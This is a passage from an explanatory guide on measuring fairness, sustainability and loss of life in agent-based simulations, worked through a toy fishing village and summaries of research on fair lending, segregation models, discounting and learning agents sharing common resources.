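| Groups compared | Open access | Family quotas | Low equal quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| X family and Y family | 25 and 25, gap **0** | 24 and 16, gap **8** | 12 and 12, gap **0** |
| Young and old | 40 and 10, gap **30** | 20 and 20, gap **0** | 12 and 12, gap **0** |

If the program stores only each villager's family, open access looks free of discrimination and family quotas look biased. If it stores only each villager's age, the results are reversed. The modeller may well have determined the result months earlier by choosing which attributes to give the agents, without thinking of that as a moral decision.

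If the arrangement lasts, the age gap arguably matters less than the gap between families, because the young will be old one day, whereas nobody in this village changes family. Under open access, however, the stock would run out in season 19. X1 and Y1 have 40 seasons of life left, but there would be no fish by the time they are as old as X2 and Y2 are now.

A modeller could record each agent's age and family, then compare young Xs, old Xs, young Ys and old Ys. This would catch a policy that harms only the old members of one family, which a comparison by age or family alone might miss. But each further division leaves fewer agents per group, and averages over small groups vary more by chance.

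Chance can also produce gaps between large groups. In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), randomness drives two groups with the same advantages apart in the short run, although on average they reach parity in the long run. A gap in one run is therefore weak evidence that the rules favour either group. Averaging over many seeds helps, provided that the modeller decides whether to average the signed gap or its size. If group A leads by 10 in half the runs and group B leads by 10 in the other half, the average signed gap is 0 and the average size is 10. The signed average is the right one for detecting a bias in the rules, and the average size shows how unequal a typical run is.

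### Three meanings of non-discrimination

Someone who objects to discrimination may want equal outcomes for groups, equal treatment of equal cases, or decisions that do not depend on group membership. A decision rule that meets one of these demands often fails to meet another.

Equality of outcomes requires the gap between groups to be zero. The gap is easy to compute, and no theory of how it arose is needed. But this criterion can classify a gap as unfair even when few people would call it discrimination, such as when one group works fewer hours by choice.

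Equal treatment of equal cases means that two people who are alike in every relevant respect should fare alike. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalized this idea in 2012 by requiring that the difference in two people's treatment not exceed the difference between the people, measured on a scale of similarity that somebody has to supply. Most of the moral judgment lies in choosing that scale. X1 and Y1 are both young and differ only in their family, so giving one 24 fish and the other 16 treats equals unequally unless family is relevant. Open access passes the test only if youth is a relevant reason for a larger catch. Youth is relevant if strength at sea is what counts, but not if need is, because every villager needs the same 1.5 fish per season.

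The last demand is counterfactual: would this person have fared differently as a member of the other group? Matt Kusner and colleagues developed it into a formal criterion, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. With real people the question is very hard to answer, since nobody can rerun a life. A simulation can run the test directly:

1. Run the model with a fixed random seed and save Y1's results.
2. Restart from the same seed with the family labels of X1 and Y1 exchanged and everything else unchanged.
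3. Compare Y1's results in the two runs.
4. Repeat with other agents and other seeds.

The exchange raises Y1's catch from 16 to 24 under family quotas but makes no difference under open access. Exchanging the age labels of Y1 and Y2 lowers Y1's catch by 30 fish under open access but makes no difference under family quotas. The modeller still has to choose which label to test.

Running the simulation twice with the same random seed, changing only a villager's label, separates the effect of the label from luck. Suppose the village gives guard duty to Y1, the young member of the Y family. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 for each villager, who drowns if the number is below their risk. Under the low equal quota, Y1's risk is 0.15 as the guard and 0 with an X label. Because the seed is fixed, Y1 draws the same number in both runs. If that number is 0.12, Y1 drowns as the guard and survives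 with the X label, so the label alone explains the death.

Three details can spoil the test:

- The modeller should exchange two labels and not just change one. If the council gave the X family 48 fish to share, adding a third member would shrink everyone's portion, and the comparison would mix up the effect of the label with the effect of a larger family.
- The same seed gives the same luck only while the program draws random numbers in the same order. If Y1's new label leads to one extra draw, every later draw in the run shifts to a different agent. Giving each agent its own stream of random numbers prevents this.
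- The timing of the exchange changes the question. Imagine a lender that looks only at wealth, in a society where one group earned less for years. Exchanging two applicants' labels just before the decision has no effect, so the lender passes. Exchanging them at the start of the run gives them different careers and different savings, and the lender may then decide differently.

The early exchange measures every effect of group membership in the model, while the late one measures only its effect on that decision. The right choice depends on the purpose. A bank's regulator may care most about the late exchange, but the early one is better for judging whether the whole society is fair.

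Critics of counterfactual fairness object that a label such as race can't be changed on its own, because it is bound up with where a person lives, how others treat them and much else. In a simulation, the modeller can change the label alone, and it has only the effects written into the code. The test therefore shows exactly how the label affects outcomes in the model, but it can't reveal a form of discrimination that the modeller left out.

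### Group criteria that cannot all hold

For programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, researchers have proposed further fairness criteria based on the programs' errors. Two proofs about risk scores, in criminal justice and elsewhere, show that several attractive criteria conflict. One is in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and the other is in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), by Alexandra Chouldechova.

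For example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 would repay a loan, and in group B, only 20 would. The lender can't tell exactly who will repay, but it meets two criteria in both groups: it approves 80% of the applicants who would repay, and 80% of the loans it makes are repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 40 | 16 |
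| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Would default and get a loan | 10 | 4 |
| Share of defaulters who get a loan | 20% | 5% |

An applicant who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. The lender can remove that difference by approving 16 of the 80 defaulters in group B, the same 20% as in group A. But then only 16 of its 32 loans to group B get repaid. Someone looking at the loan book would see a repayment rate of 50% for group B and 80% for group A, and might conclude that the lender applies a lower standard to group B.

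The conflict follows from an identity in Chouldechova's paper. If p is the share of a group who would repay, v is the share of its loans that get repaid and t is the share of its good applicants who get loans, then the share of its defaulters who get loans is:

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

If two groups have the same v and t but a different p, they must have a different f, unless v is 1 (no loan ever fails) or t is 0 (no good applicant gets a loan). Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for risk scores. A score is calibrated if a given value means the same probability in each group. A calibrated score cannot also have the same average across groups for people with the same eventual outcome, unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

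The modeller chooses the base rate of repayment for each group. If a simulation starts with two groups that are equally likely to repay, the conflict between fairness measures disappears, and a lending rule can look better than it would with unequal groups. But the modeller also has an advantage over a bank, which never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. A simulation can store each applicant's true chance of default, hidden from the simulated lender, and compute every error rate over the whole population.

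### Separation that nobody asked for

The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model shows how far two groups can separate without a rule that favours either of them. Agents of two colours start at random places on a grid with some empty squares. Each agent moves if too few of its immediate neighbours share its colour. Uri Wilensky built a version for NetLogo, a program for making such models. When its agents move unless at least 30% of their neighbours share their colour, the average share of same-colour neighbours rises to about 70%.

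When the groups are equally large, random placement gives agents about 50% neighbours of their own colour on average. An agent with eight neighbours needs only three of its own colour, so most agents are content at the start. The separation builds up through the few that move. When an agent leaves, nearby agents of the same colour lose a similar neighbour, which may push one of them below the threshold. Its arrival may do the same to agents of the other colour in its new neighbourhood.

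The gap in average contentment between the two colours is about zero even in a thoroughly divided town, because both colours follow the same rule in equal numbers. A modeller who cares about integration therefore has to measure it separately, for instance by the average share of neighbours of the same colour. The division is not necessarily unfair. In Schelling's model all squares are equally good, so living apart disadvantages nobody, but it would if the modeller attached schools or jobs to particular squares.

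*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* adds a network effect to its model and finds that a very small affinity advantage for one group is enough to keep the groups apart in the long term. It concludes that unfairness can and will reappear even after a society has reached demographic parity, meaning equal rates of success in each group.

### Fair lending over many steps

Most fairness criteria apply to a single round of decisions. In lending, each round affects the next, because repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) models one step of this feedback, and *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) simulates many.

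*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a lending simulation in which applicants belong to groups with different starting distributions of credit scores. An applicant's chance of repaying depends on their score. The lender sets either a common approval threshold or a separate one for each group. Repayment raises the borrower's score and default lowers it. D'Amour and colleagues compared a lender that maximises profit with one that does so subject to equality of opportunity, which requires approving the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group.

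According to SwissCognitive's *Googles new ML fairness gym has a clear mission* (2020), the equal-opportunity lender sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximiser would have, so it lent to more people who then defaulted. That group's scores fell further than the other's, and the credit gap widened. A lower threshold can therefore harm the people it is meant to help. If a repaid loan raises a score by one point and a default lowers it by one, lending to someone with a 40% chance of repaying changes their score by 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2 points on average.

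D'Amour and colleagues also found that a lender can satisfy equality of opportunity at every step and violate it over the whole run. Srinivasan attributes this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data fails in the total. Suppose a lender approves 80% of creditworthy applicants from both groups in a good year and 40% in a bad year. If group A has 80 such applicants in the good year and 20 in the bad year, 72 of its 100 get loans. If group B has 20 in the good year and 80 in the bad year, only 48 of its 100 do. A modeller who reports the criterion has to say whether it applies to each step or to the whole run.

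A July 2026 successor adds people's decisions about whether to apply at all. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using a real dataset on income to set the starting conditions, in which men are wealthier. Members of wealthier groups apply more often, and so do members of groups that have recently had loans approved. The lender learns its policy by trial and error. Palit and colleagues gave it different aims in addition to profit and averaged the results over 10 seeds. For the learning method that takes the population's response into account, they were:

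| Aim besides profit | Final wealth gap | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,181 | 7.50 |
| Reduce the gap in approval of creditworthy applicants | 1,087 | 7.44 |
| Raise the lower of the two groups' approval rates | 208 | 6.71 |
| Reduce the gap in wealth | 46.5 | 4.91 |
| Raise the poorer group's wealth | 3,082 | 1.27 |

As expected, the lender that learned to reduce the wealth gap ended with the smallest one. Equality of opportunity did hardly better than profit alone, because the criterion covers only people who apply and women were ceasing to apply. The lender soon brought the difference in approval rates down to about 0.01, and after that the requirement no longer affected its decisions. Meanwhile men, who started out richer, filed about four times as many applications and received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in any one episode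 fell to 1.8% from a peak of 5 to 7%.

Two rows of the table need caution. The average gap of 208 has a standard deviation of 1,329 across the 10 seeds. If the gaps were absolute values, their standard deviation could be at most about 660, so men were presumably well ahead in some runs and women in others, and the differences cancelled out. The last row is a version of maximin for groups, and under it women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's. A lender that served the poorer group should have switched to the men at some point. Palit and colleagues attribute the poor result to a one-sided learning signal, which suggests that this lender learned its aim badly and that the result is weak evidence against the aim itself.

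The two lending models also give different results for the profit-maximiser. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, it did not cause the long-term harm that the equal-opportunity lender did, but in Eutopia the two lenders were almost equally harmful. The models also treat defaults differently. In Eutopia, a borrower who defaults keeps the same wealth, so a loan can never hurt anyone, and harm comes only from missing out on a loan. In the earlier model, a default lowers the borrower's score. Whether generous lending helps a poor group depends on facts about debt that neither simulation was designed to establish.

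The ranking may change again if people can leave. In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, applicants in a social network can opt out depending on how fair the bank seems to them. A causal fairness rule, from the same family as the label-swap test, kept both groups participating at similar rates and led to less long-term unfairness.

*FairSense* (2025) tries to give such work a stronger empirical basis by taking its assumptions about lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing from published studies. It compares its results with earlier analyses of the same systems rather than with real-world outcomes, and those analyses may share its assumptions. It describes its method as a "what-if" analysis, which also describes the other lending models here.

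### When fairness means punishing tax evaders

Montes and Sierra's simulation of a tax society, in which an algorithm searches for the best rules, uses separate formulas for equality and fairness. The society has 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100, and 10 of them always try to evade tax. At each step the state collects a share of everyone's wealth, fines the evaders it catches, invests the money at 5% and pays it out again. Each fifth of the population, ranked by wealth, can have its own collection and payment rates.

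After 10 steps, Montes and Sierra score the outcome from −1 to 1:

- Equality = 1 − 2 × (Gini index)
- Fairness = 2 × (share of evaders who are in the poorest fifth) − 1

Fairness here means that tax evaders end up poor. It doesn't measure how the worst-off, honest agents or groups in the usual sense fare. Someone who read only that the algorithm found "optimally fair" taxes would probably take "fair" to mean something else.

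| | Rules best for equality | Rules best for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 |
| Tax on the richest two fifths, per step | 35% and 27% | 72% and 66% |
| Share of the fund paid to the poorest fifth | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% |
| Fine on top of the tax due | 61% | 56% |

The best rules for the two values are very different, though punishments are about as likely and as heavy in both columns. The rules for fairness take most of the wealth of the upper fifths, where uncaught evaders gather, and send much of it to the middle, where most agents are honest. They also pay almost nothing to the poorest fifth, so evaders who land there stay there. That fifth has 40 places and there are only 10 evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are stuck there too, and they don't affect the fairness score.

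Montes and Sierra describe the rules for equality as very neglectful of fairness because the fairness score is negative. The score is negative whenever fewer than 50% of evaders are in the poorest fifth. Under the equality rules it is −0.28, which means that 36% are. Before any taxes it is −0.59, or about 20%, which is what chance would produce. By Montes and Sierra's own measure, then, the equality rules made the society fairer than it was, even though the score stayed below zero.

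In the plotted run under the equality rules, however, most evaders end up as the richest people in the society. The formula barely reflects this because it depends only on whether an evader is in the bottom fifth, so an evader just above that line counts the same as the wealthiest one. Montes and Sierra acknowledge in an earlier version of the work, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), that rich evaders clearly go against our sense of a fair tax code and that the formula does not explicitly capture them.

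The Gini index does not capture them either. With a score of 0.95 the index is only 0.025, so the evaders are only slightly richer, but because the index ignores who is rich, it cannot distinguish a society whose richest members are evaders from one whose richest members are honest workers. *Microscopic models for the study of taxpayer audit effects* (2016) describes the same problem in a different tax model. Evasion raises the Gini index considerably in that model, but the increase does not adequately reflect the injustice, since at an evasion level of 40% the evaders can be up to about 30% wealthier on average than everyone else. The 30% figure measures the gap between two groups, evaders and honest taxpayers, and Montes and Sierra could have computed such a gap from the variables they already had.

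## Measuring sustainability

The fairness measures compare the villagers with one another and do not include the fish left in the sea. A sustainability measure has to track something over time. This could be the fish stock or the villagers' livelihood, the two options compared earlier, but there are others.

### Four things that can last

"Sustainable" can mean that a stock stays above a threshold, that a harvest can continue, that people's welfare does not fall, or that a society lasts. The table shows one way to measure each, assuming a threshold of 50 fish and, as before, that every villager needs 1.5 fish per season.

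| What lasts | What the program counts | Open access | Family quotas | Low equal quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stock | Seasons that end with at least 50 fish | 10 | 16 | No end |
| The harvest | Season in which the stock runs out | 19 | 32 | Never |
| Welfare | First season in which the total catch falls | 20 | 32 | Never |
| The society | Seasons in which all four villagers have enough | 0 | 31 | 0 |

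As before, the stock falls by 5 fish per season under open access and by 3 under family quotas, and it stays full under the low equal quota. Under open access, 10 fish therefore remain at the start of season 19, and the villagers catch them all. Under family quotas, 10 fish remain after season 30. The villagers catch 8 in season 31, 5 grow back, and they catch the last 7 in season 32.

The size of the stock alone does not show whether the harvest can last. After five seasons of open access, the sea still holds 75 fish, well above the threshold, although the villagers are catching twice what grows back. A village that had fished the stock down to 10 could take 5 per season forever, but only because regrowth in this model is the same at every level above zero. Most real fish stocks produce fewer young when few adults remain, so copying this rule would make running down the stock look safer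 than it is.

Economists usually define sustainability by welfare. In *Weak and Strong Sustainability in the SEEA*, Dietz and Neumayer (2006) count development as sustainable if it does not reduce the capacity to provide "non-declining per capita utility". Capacity matters because it can fall before welfare does. Open access reduces the village's capacity to feed itself from the first season, but the catch stays at 10 until the fish are gone, so a modeller who tracked only the catch would see no problem until season 20. A test for falling welfare would also count the low equal quota as sustainable, even though everyone under it is permanently hungry.

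If the villagers have no other food, they will starve or leave under the low equal quota, even though the sea is full of fish. No fishing policy can feed all four forever, because they need 6 fish per season and only 5 grow back. A quota of exactly 1.5 fish each would feed everyone for 95 seasons and then empty the sea. A society can also last even when many of its members die, as in Sugarscape, where the population levels off only after many agents have starved.

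### Weak and strong sustainability

The village could survive the loss of its fish if the villagers found another way to support themselves. Economists disagree about how far "produced capital", the things people make, such as boats and workshops, can replace "natural capital", which is what nature provides. Weak sustainability allows this replacement as long as total capital does not fall. Strong sustainability requires at least some natural capital to be preserved, however much produced capital there is.

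A program that tests for weak sustainability needs a price for everything, so that it can add fish to workshops. Dietz and Neumayer recommend a measure called genuine saving:

GS = GNP − C − D<sub>p</sub> − D<sub>n</sub>

Here GNP is the value of what a country's residents produce, C is what they consume, and D<sub>p</sub> and D<sub>n</sub> are the losses of produced and natural capital. If genuine saving stays below zero, the country is using up its capital.

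Suppose a fish is worth one coin. Under open access, the village produces 10 coins per season and the stock falls by 5. If the villagers consume 5 coins and invest 5 in a workshop that does not wear out, genuine saving is 10 − 5 − 0 − 5 = 0, and the village passes. If they keep investing the value of every fish the stock loses, they will own a workshop worth 100 coins by the time the sea is empty. At a return of 6% per season, it would earn 6 coins, enough to buy food for all four villagers, whom the sea could not feed indefinitely.

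That is a good argument for weak sustainability, but it depends on the price and on somebody having food to sell. If a living fish were worth 2 coins because it also fed seals and attracted visitors, genuine saving would be −5. Produced wealth can also disappear. The Pacific island of Nauru mined its phosphate until about 80% of the land was uninhabitable, then lost almost all of the trust fund meant to replace it.

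Dietz and Neumayer say at least one of three conditions must hold for weak sustainability to work: natural resources are extremely abundant, produced capital can easily substitute for them even when very little is left, or technology raises their productivity faster than people use them up. They think substitution is most plausible for raw materials and almost certainly impossible for basic life support such as breathable air and a stable climate. They are also cautious because people do not fully understand natural systems, some losses are irreversible, and more consumption may not be an ethically acceptable replacement for nature.

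Strong sustainability has two main versions. One preserves the total value of natural capital, so a country might compensate for burning coal by investing in wind farms. Dietz and Neumayer object that this still lets any part of nature replace any other. The other version preserves "critical" natural capital in physical terms. According to *Strong sustainability in the SEEA and the wider indicator landscape* (2025), this requires identifying the critical elements and setting a level at which to preserve each one. A simulation therefore needs a separate stock variable and limit for each element, and money cannot offset a breach of any limit.

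Official statisticians face the same choice. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating figures such as GDP, treats past development as sustainable if total real wealth has not declined. Femia, Grammatikopoulou and colleagues argue in *Issue paper on Natural capital* that measuring natural capital in money this way implies the weak view. As an alternative, they cite South Africa's accounts, which record the condition of ecosystems in physical units and convert these measurements into money only where that is useful.

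Dietz and Neumayer consider both views unfalsifiable because each rests on claims about the distant future. A simulation cannot settle the matter either, since its author decides what can replace what. Whether the village can survive without fish depends on whether the code lets villagers buy other food with their workshop earnings.

### How far ahead to count

A modeller may prefer to add up the catch and let the total reveal any damage to the stock. The result then depends on the horizon, the number of seasons over which the program counts:

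| Seasons counted | Open access | Family quotas | Low equal quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **100** | 80 | 48 |
| 30 | 190 | **240** | 144 |
| 60 | 190 | 255 | **288** |

Family quotas overtake open access in season 24, and the low equal quota overtakes both in season 54. Open access gives the largest total over the 12 seasons the old villagers have left to live, and family quotas give the largest total over the 40 seasons the young have left. The low equal quota comes first only after everyone now in the village has died, so a modeller who stops at season 40 effectively leaves later generations out of the calculation.

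Discounting avoids a sudden cut-off. The modeller multiplies each later season's catch by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once more than the season before:

V = c<sub>1</sub> + γc<sub>2</sub> + γ²c<sub>3</sub> + …

Here c<sub>1</sub> is the first season's catch, and the sum has infinitely many terms. For the low equal quota, the sum equals 4.8 / (1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Open access | Family quotas | Low equal quota |
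|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | **86.5** | 77.2 | 48 |
| 0.97 | 146.5 | **165.7** | 160 |
| 0.99 | 173.8 | 219.3 | **480** |

The best policy changes at discount factors of about 0.941 and 0.972. The weights on all seasons add up to 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10, 33 and 100 for the factors in the table, so each factor works somewhat like a horizon of that many seasons.

The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a time step. If a modeller splits each season into three monthly steps and keeps a factor of 0.97 per step, the factor per season drops to about 0.91. Open access would then replace family quotas as the best policy, even though the modeller did not intend to change how much the future counts.

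### Whether later people should count for less

With a discount factor of 0.90 per season, one fish today is worth as much as 194 fish fifty seasons from now. The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they come later is "ethically indefensible". Derek Parfit argued that an injury does not matter less because it happens a thousand miles away, so it is hard to see why it should matter less because it happens years from now.

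Defenders of discounting have several replies. Later people may never exist, and if the village has a 3% chance of being abandoned each season, multiplying by 0.97 simply gives the expected value. Later people may also be richer, in which case an extra fish would do them less good. Economists combine these considerations in a formula that also goes back to Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The rate r is how quickly the value of future consumption declines, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η reflects how much less an extra unit of consumption is worth to someone richer. δ discounts future welfare itself, either because there may be nobody alive to experience it or purely because it comes later.

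Opponents of discounting can accept the arguments from risk and wealth, since neither gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. In the village, the argument from wealth can even favour later people. Their catch never grows and may fall to zero, so g is zero or negative, and an extra fish would do them at least as much good as it would do the present villagers.

The harder dispute is about whether to discount welfare only because it comes later. Kenneth Arrow argued that people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them, and that morality could demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation if future welfare were not discounted. For example, a policy might give the village no fish for ten seasons and then 4.9 per season forever. Without discounting, its total eventually exceeds that of the low equal quota, which gives 4.8 per season, because an endless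 gain of 0.1 per season outweighs a loss of 48. Critics can answer that such a policy is wrong because it starves people, and that a limit on hunger would rule it out without counting later lives for less.

Climate economists have had the same dispute over specific discount rates. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government discounted welfare by 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance of human extinction. William Nordhaus objected that this rate was too low to fit how people actually save and invest, and used 1.5%. Welfare a century away counts for about 90% as much as present welfare at Stern's rate and about 23% as much at Nordhaus's. But if a season in the village lasts a year, both rates favour the low equal quota, so the modeller would not have to choose between the rates.

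A modeller can separate these reasons for discounting by programming the risk of abandonment as a random event and measuring welfare instead of fish. Any remaining discount is then a moral choice, and reporting the results for several discount factors shows whether that choice changes the conclusions.

### Learning to share a commons

Among learning agents, an unsustainable harvest can arise without anyone choosing it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) places agents, twelve in the main experiments, on a grid where they earn rewards by collecting apples. A picked apple is more likely to grow back if other apples remain nearby. The chance per time step is 0 with no apples nearby, 0.01 with one or two, 0.05 with three or four, and 0.1 with more. If the agents strip an area bare, it stays bare until the episode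 ends after 1,000 steps and the game resets.

Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses reward directly, but the removed agent cannot collect apples during that time. Each agent learns independently from its own rewards.

Perolat and colleagues used four outcome measures, each averaged over episodes. Below, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps and R<sub>i</sub> is agent i's total reward.

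- Efficiency = Σ<sub>i</sub> R<sub>i</sub> / T
- Equality = 1 − (Gini index of the total rewards R<sub>i</sub>)
- Sustainability = Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub> / N, where t<sub>i</sub> is the average time step at which agent i receives a reward
- Peace = (NT − total steps that agents spend in time-out) / T

Peace is therefore the average number of agents in play.

Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the whole map about 500 steps into each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500, the agents learned to fire at one another when apples were scarce, and later even when they were not. This left fewer agents harvesting at any moment, so the apples recovered. Efficiency and sustainability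 rose slightly above their original levels, while peace declined.

A lone agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, which suggests that the collapse came mainly from competition. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent took over a territory, kept others out and maintained the apples inside, while the other agents mostly exhausted the rest of the map. When every agent had a beam, inequality was higher on maps with walls and few entrances, because an agent that learned early to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples.

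Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may be a powerful way to achieve sustainable use, but in this game it worked by forcing agents out of play. Measuring peace as well was a good decision, because a modeller who read only the efficiency and sustainability scores would see an improvement and miss the fighting.

The sustainability measure has weaknesses of its own. In the village, where everyone catches some fish every season until the stock runs out, it gives:

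| Seasons counted | Open access | Family quotas | Low equal quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 16.5 | 30.5 |

After ten seasons, all three policies score 5.5, the average of the numbers from 1 to 10, even though their fish stocks are 50, 70 and 100. After thirty seasons, family quotas still tie with the low equal quota, even though they leave only 10 fish in the sea. The measure doesn't reflect depletion until catches stop.

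The measure can also give depletion a high score. Suppose the villagers rest for five seasons and then catch 24 fish in each of the next five. They empty the sea in season 10 and score 8, well above the score for the low equal quota. The measure works better in the apple game, where the apples run out halfway through an episode, but even there it should accompany a count of the apples left.

### Survival time and restraint

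A more direct measure is survival time, the number of steps until a resource falls below a chosen level. Researchers also use it in GovSim, a set of experiments with language-model agents. It is easy to understand, but a run that ends before the resource falls below that level gives only a lower bound. In a 30-season run, the resource survives for "at least 30" seasons under both family quotas and the low equal quota, and an average that treated those results as exactly 30 would hide the difference.

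*A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink et al., 2020) measures restraint. Four learning agents control valves on a shared water plant, and restraint is the share of time that an agent keeps its valve closed. If the water runs out, the episode ends early and the agents lose all their later rewards.

The amount of restraint agents need depends on how quickly the water returns. With all four valves open, the plant loses 0.1 units per step. If 0.1 units flow back per step, nobody needs to hold back, but if only 0.03 do, the valves have to stay closed about 70% of the time. As expected, Pretorius and colleagues found that agents generally showed more restraint as the inflow fell. At the lowest inflow, however, when restraint was most needed, it dropped markedly under three of the learning methods in which agents could not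 send each other messages.

### A planner for a shared pool

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to manage a pool and then tested it on people. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, the planner divides some or all of it among four players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40% before it goes back into the pool, and an empty pool cannot recover.

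The planner's reward is the total that players keep over all the rounds, and it includes no separate term for sustainability or equality. In this game, sustainable behaviour soon produces a higher total. If the players keep everything in the first round, they get 200 units and the game ends. If they return five sevenths of what they receive, the pool stays full and they keep about 57 units per round, which adds up to more than 200 by round four. The village's fish stock regrows far more slowly, so a planner that maximised the total catch over ten seasons would have no such reason to protect it.

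Koster and colleagues compared the planner with simple rules of the form:

e<sub>i</sub> = w × R / 4 + (1 − w) × R × c<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>j</sub>

Player i receives e<sub>i</sub> from a pool of R units after returning c<sub>i</sub> in the previous round. A weight w of 1 gives everyone an equal share, 0 makes shares proportional to what players returned, and 0.5 mixes the two.

The researchers first recorded people playing under various rules and trained neural networks to imitate them. The planner learned by trial and error on these virtual players. It then faced real ones, in an experiment with 640 people in groups of four, with 40 groups under each rule:

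| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four active | Gini index of players' totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | 55% | Just over 0.2 |

(The paper describes the last 55% as a share of the games that lasted. But 26 games lasted, and no whole number of them makes 55%, whereas 22 of all 40 does.)

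Players kept about 150% more under the planner than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the simple rules. The equal and mixed rules had a low Gini index largely because the pool usually collapsed and nobody got much. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on, and often only one player was left to maintain the pool.

The planner did not keep the pool going significantly longer than the proportional rule, but the 40-round cap limits that comparison. In longer games with virtual players, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the planner and 105 under the proportional rule. The standard deviation under the planner was 251 rounds, so many of its games were much shorter than the average.

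The planner learned to share widely when the pool was full and to favour reliable players when it was low. It typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Koster and colleagues imitated this behaviour with a simple rule, in which the weight on equal shares is (R / 200)<sup>22</sup> and R is the number of units in the pool. The weight is 0.80 at 198 units, 0.32 at 190, and practically zero at 100.

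In a second experiment, the simple rule did about as well as the planner and divided the gains more equally. A retrained planner later produced more in total, again with more inequality. Players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. That comparison somewhat favours the rule, because players were told how the rule worked but were told only the planner's goal.

The test on real people makes this stronger evidence than a simulation alone, although all of the players were from Britain and the United States. When groups played three games in a row, their gains grew under the retrained planner but shrank under the proportional rule. This decline occurred even though the researchers had told players in the proportional groups that the pool could last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human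 behaviour* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reproduces these instructions.

### What the stock leaves out

Dietz and Neumayer divide nature's functions into providing raw materials, absorbing waste, offering amenities such as landscapes, and supporting life. The village, the apple game and the shared pool model only the provision of raw materials, so even a perfect score in any of them does not measure the other three functions.

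A model of pollution needs one variable for the waste and another for how much of it the environment can absorb. If the village's boats leak oil, the low equal quota could keep the number of fish at 100 while the oil makes them unsafe to eat. Other species need their own stocks in the model, since nets catch unwanted animals and seals go hungry when people take their prey. Official measures can have similar gaps. When Dietz and Neumayer wrote, forests were the only renewable resource in the World Bank's figures for genuine saving, so a country could have emptied its seas of fish without any loss appearing under natural capital.

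In all three models, a resource that reaches zero does not recover. Real stocks may pass the point of no return before they reach zero. Suppose the village's fish stop breeding once fewer than 40 remain after a season's catch. Under open access, the stock would fall below 40 in season 12 and reach zero in season 16. Under family quotas, it would fall below 40 in season 19 and reach zero in season 24. A ten-season run would give the same results with or without this threshold.

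Learning agents also get a fresh start after they deplete a resource. In the apple game, the trees return at the start of every episode, and the agents stripped the map many times before they learned to preserve it. A real fishing village has no such reset, so the early episodes may be a better guide to what would happen there than the late ones.

Models often leave out energy use. The fishing village model has no variable for the diesel that the boats burn, so a policy that sent villagers further out to protect the local stock could look better while using more fuel. The computers that run a simulation also use electricity, especially when they train learning agents over thousands of episodes. None of the sustainability measures above includes this electricity, so modellers have to record it separately if they want to count it.

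## Measuring the protection of life

Good scores for sustainability are compatible with many deaths, so a modeller who wants to protect life has to measure deaths and dangers directly.

### How an agent dies

Death in a simulation is a change in an agent's data, and the modeller writes the rule that triggers it. In Sugarscape, an agent dies when its reserve of sugar reaches zero. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for agents whose decisions come from large language models. Each agent's energy declines constantly, and the agent dies at 0%. The other agents can also vote to remove it.

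Other models give each agent a probability of dying in each time step. If the modeller knows only the risk P over a whole run of T steps, the risk per step is:

p = 1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/T</sup>

Under open access, each old villager has a 0.20 risk of drowning over ten seasons, which is equivalent to a risk of 0.022 per season. Dividing 0.20 by ten gives 0.020 per season, which produces a risk of only 0.183 over ten seasons.

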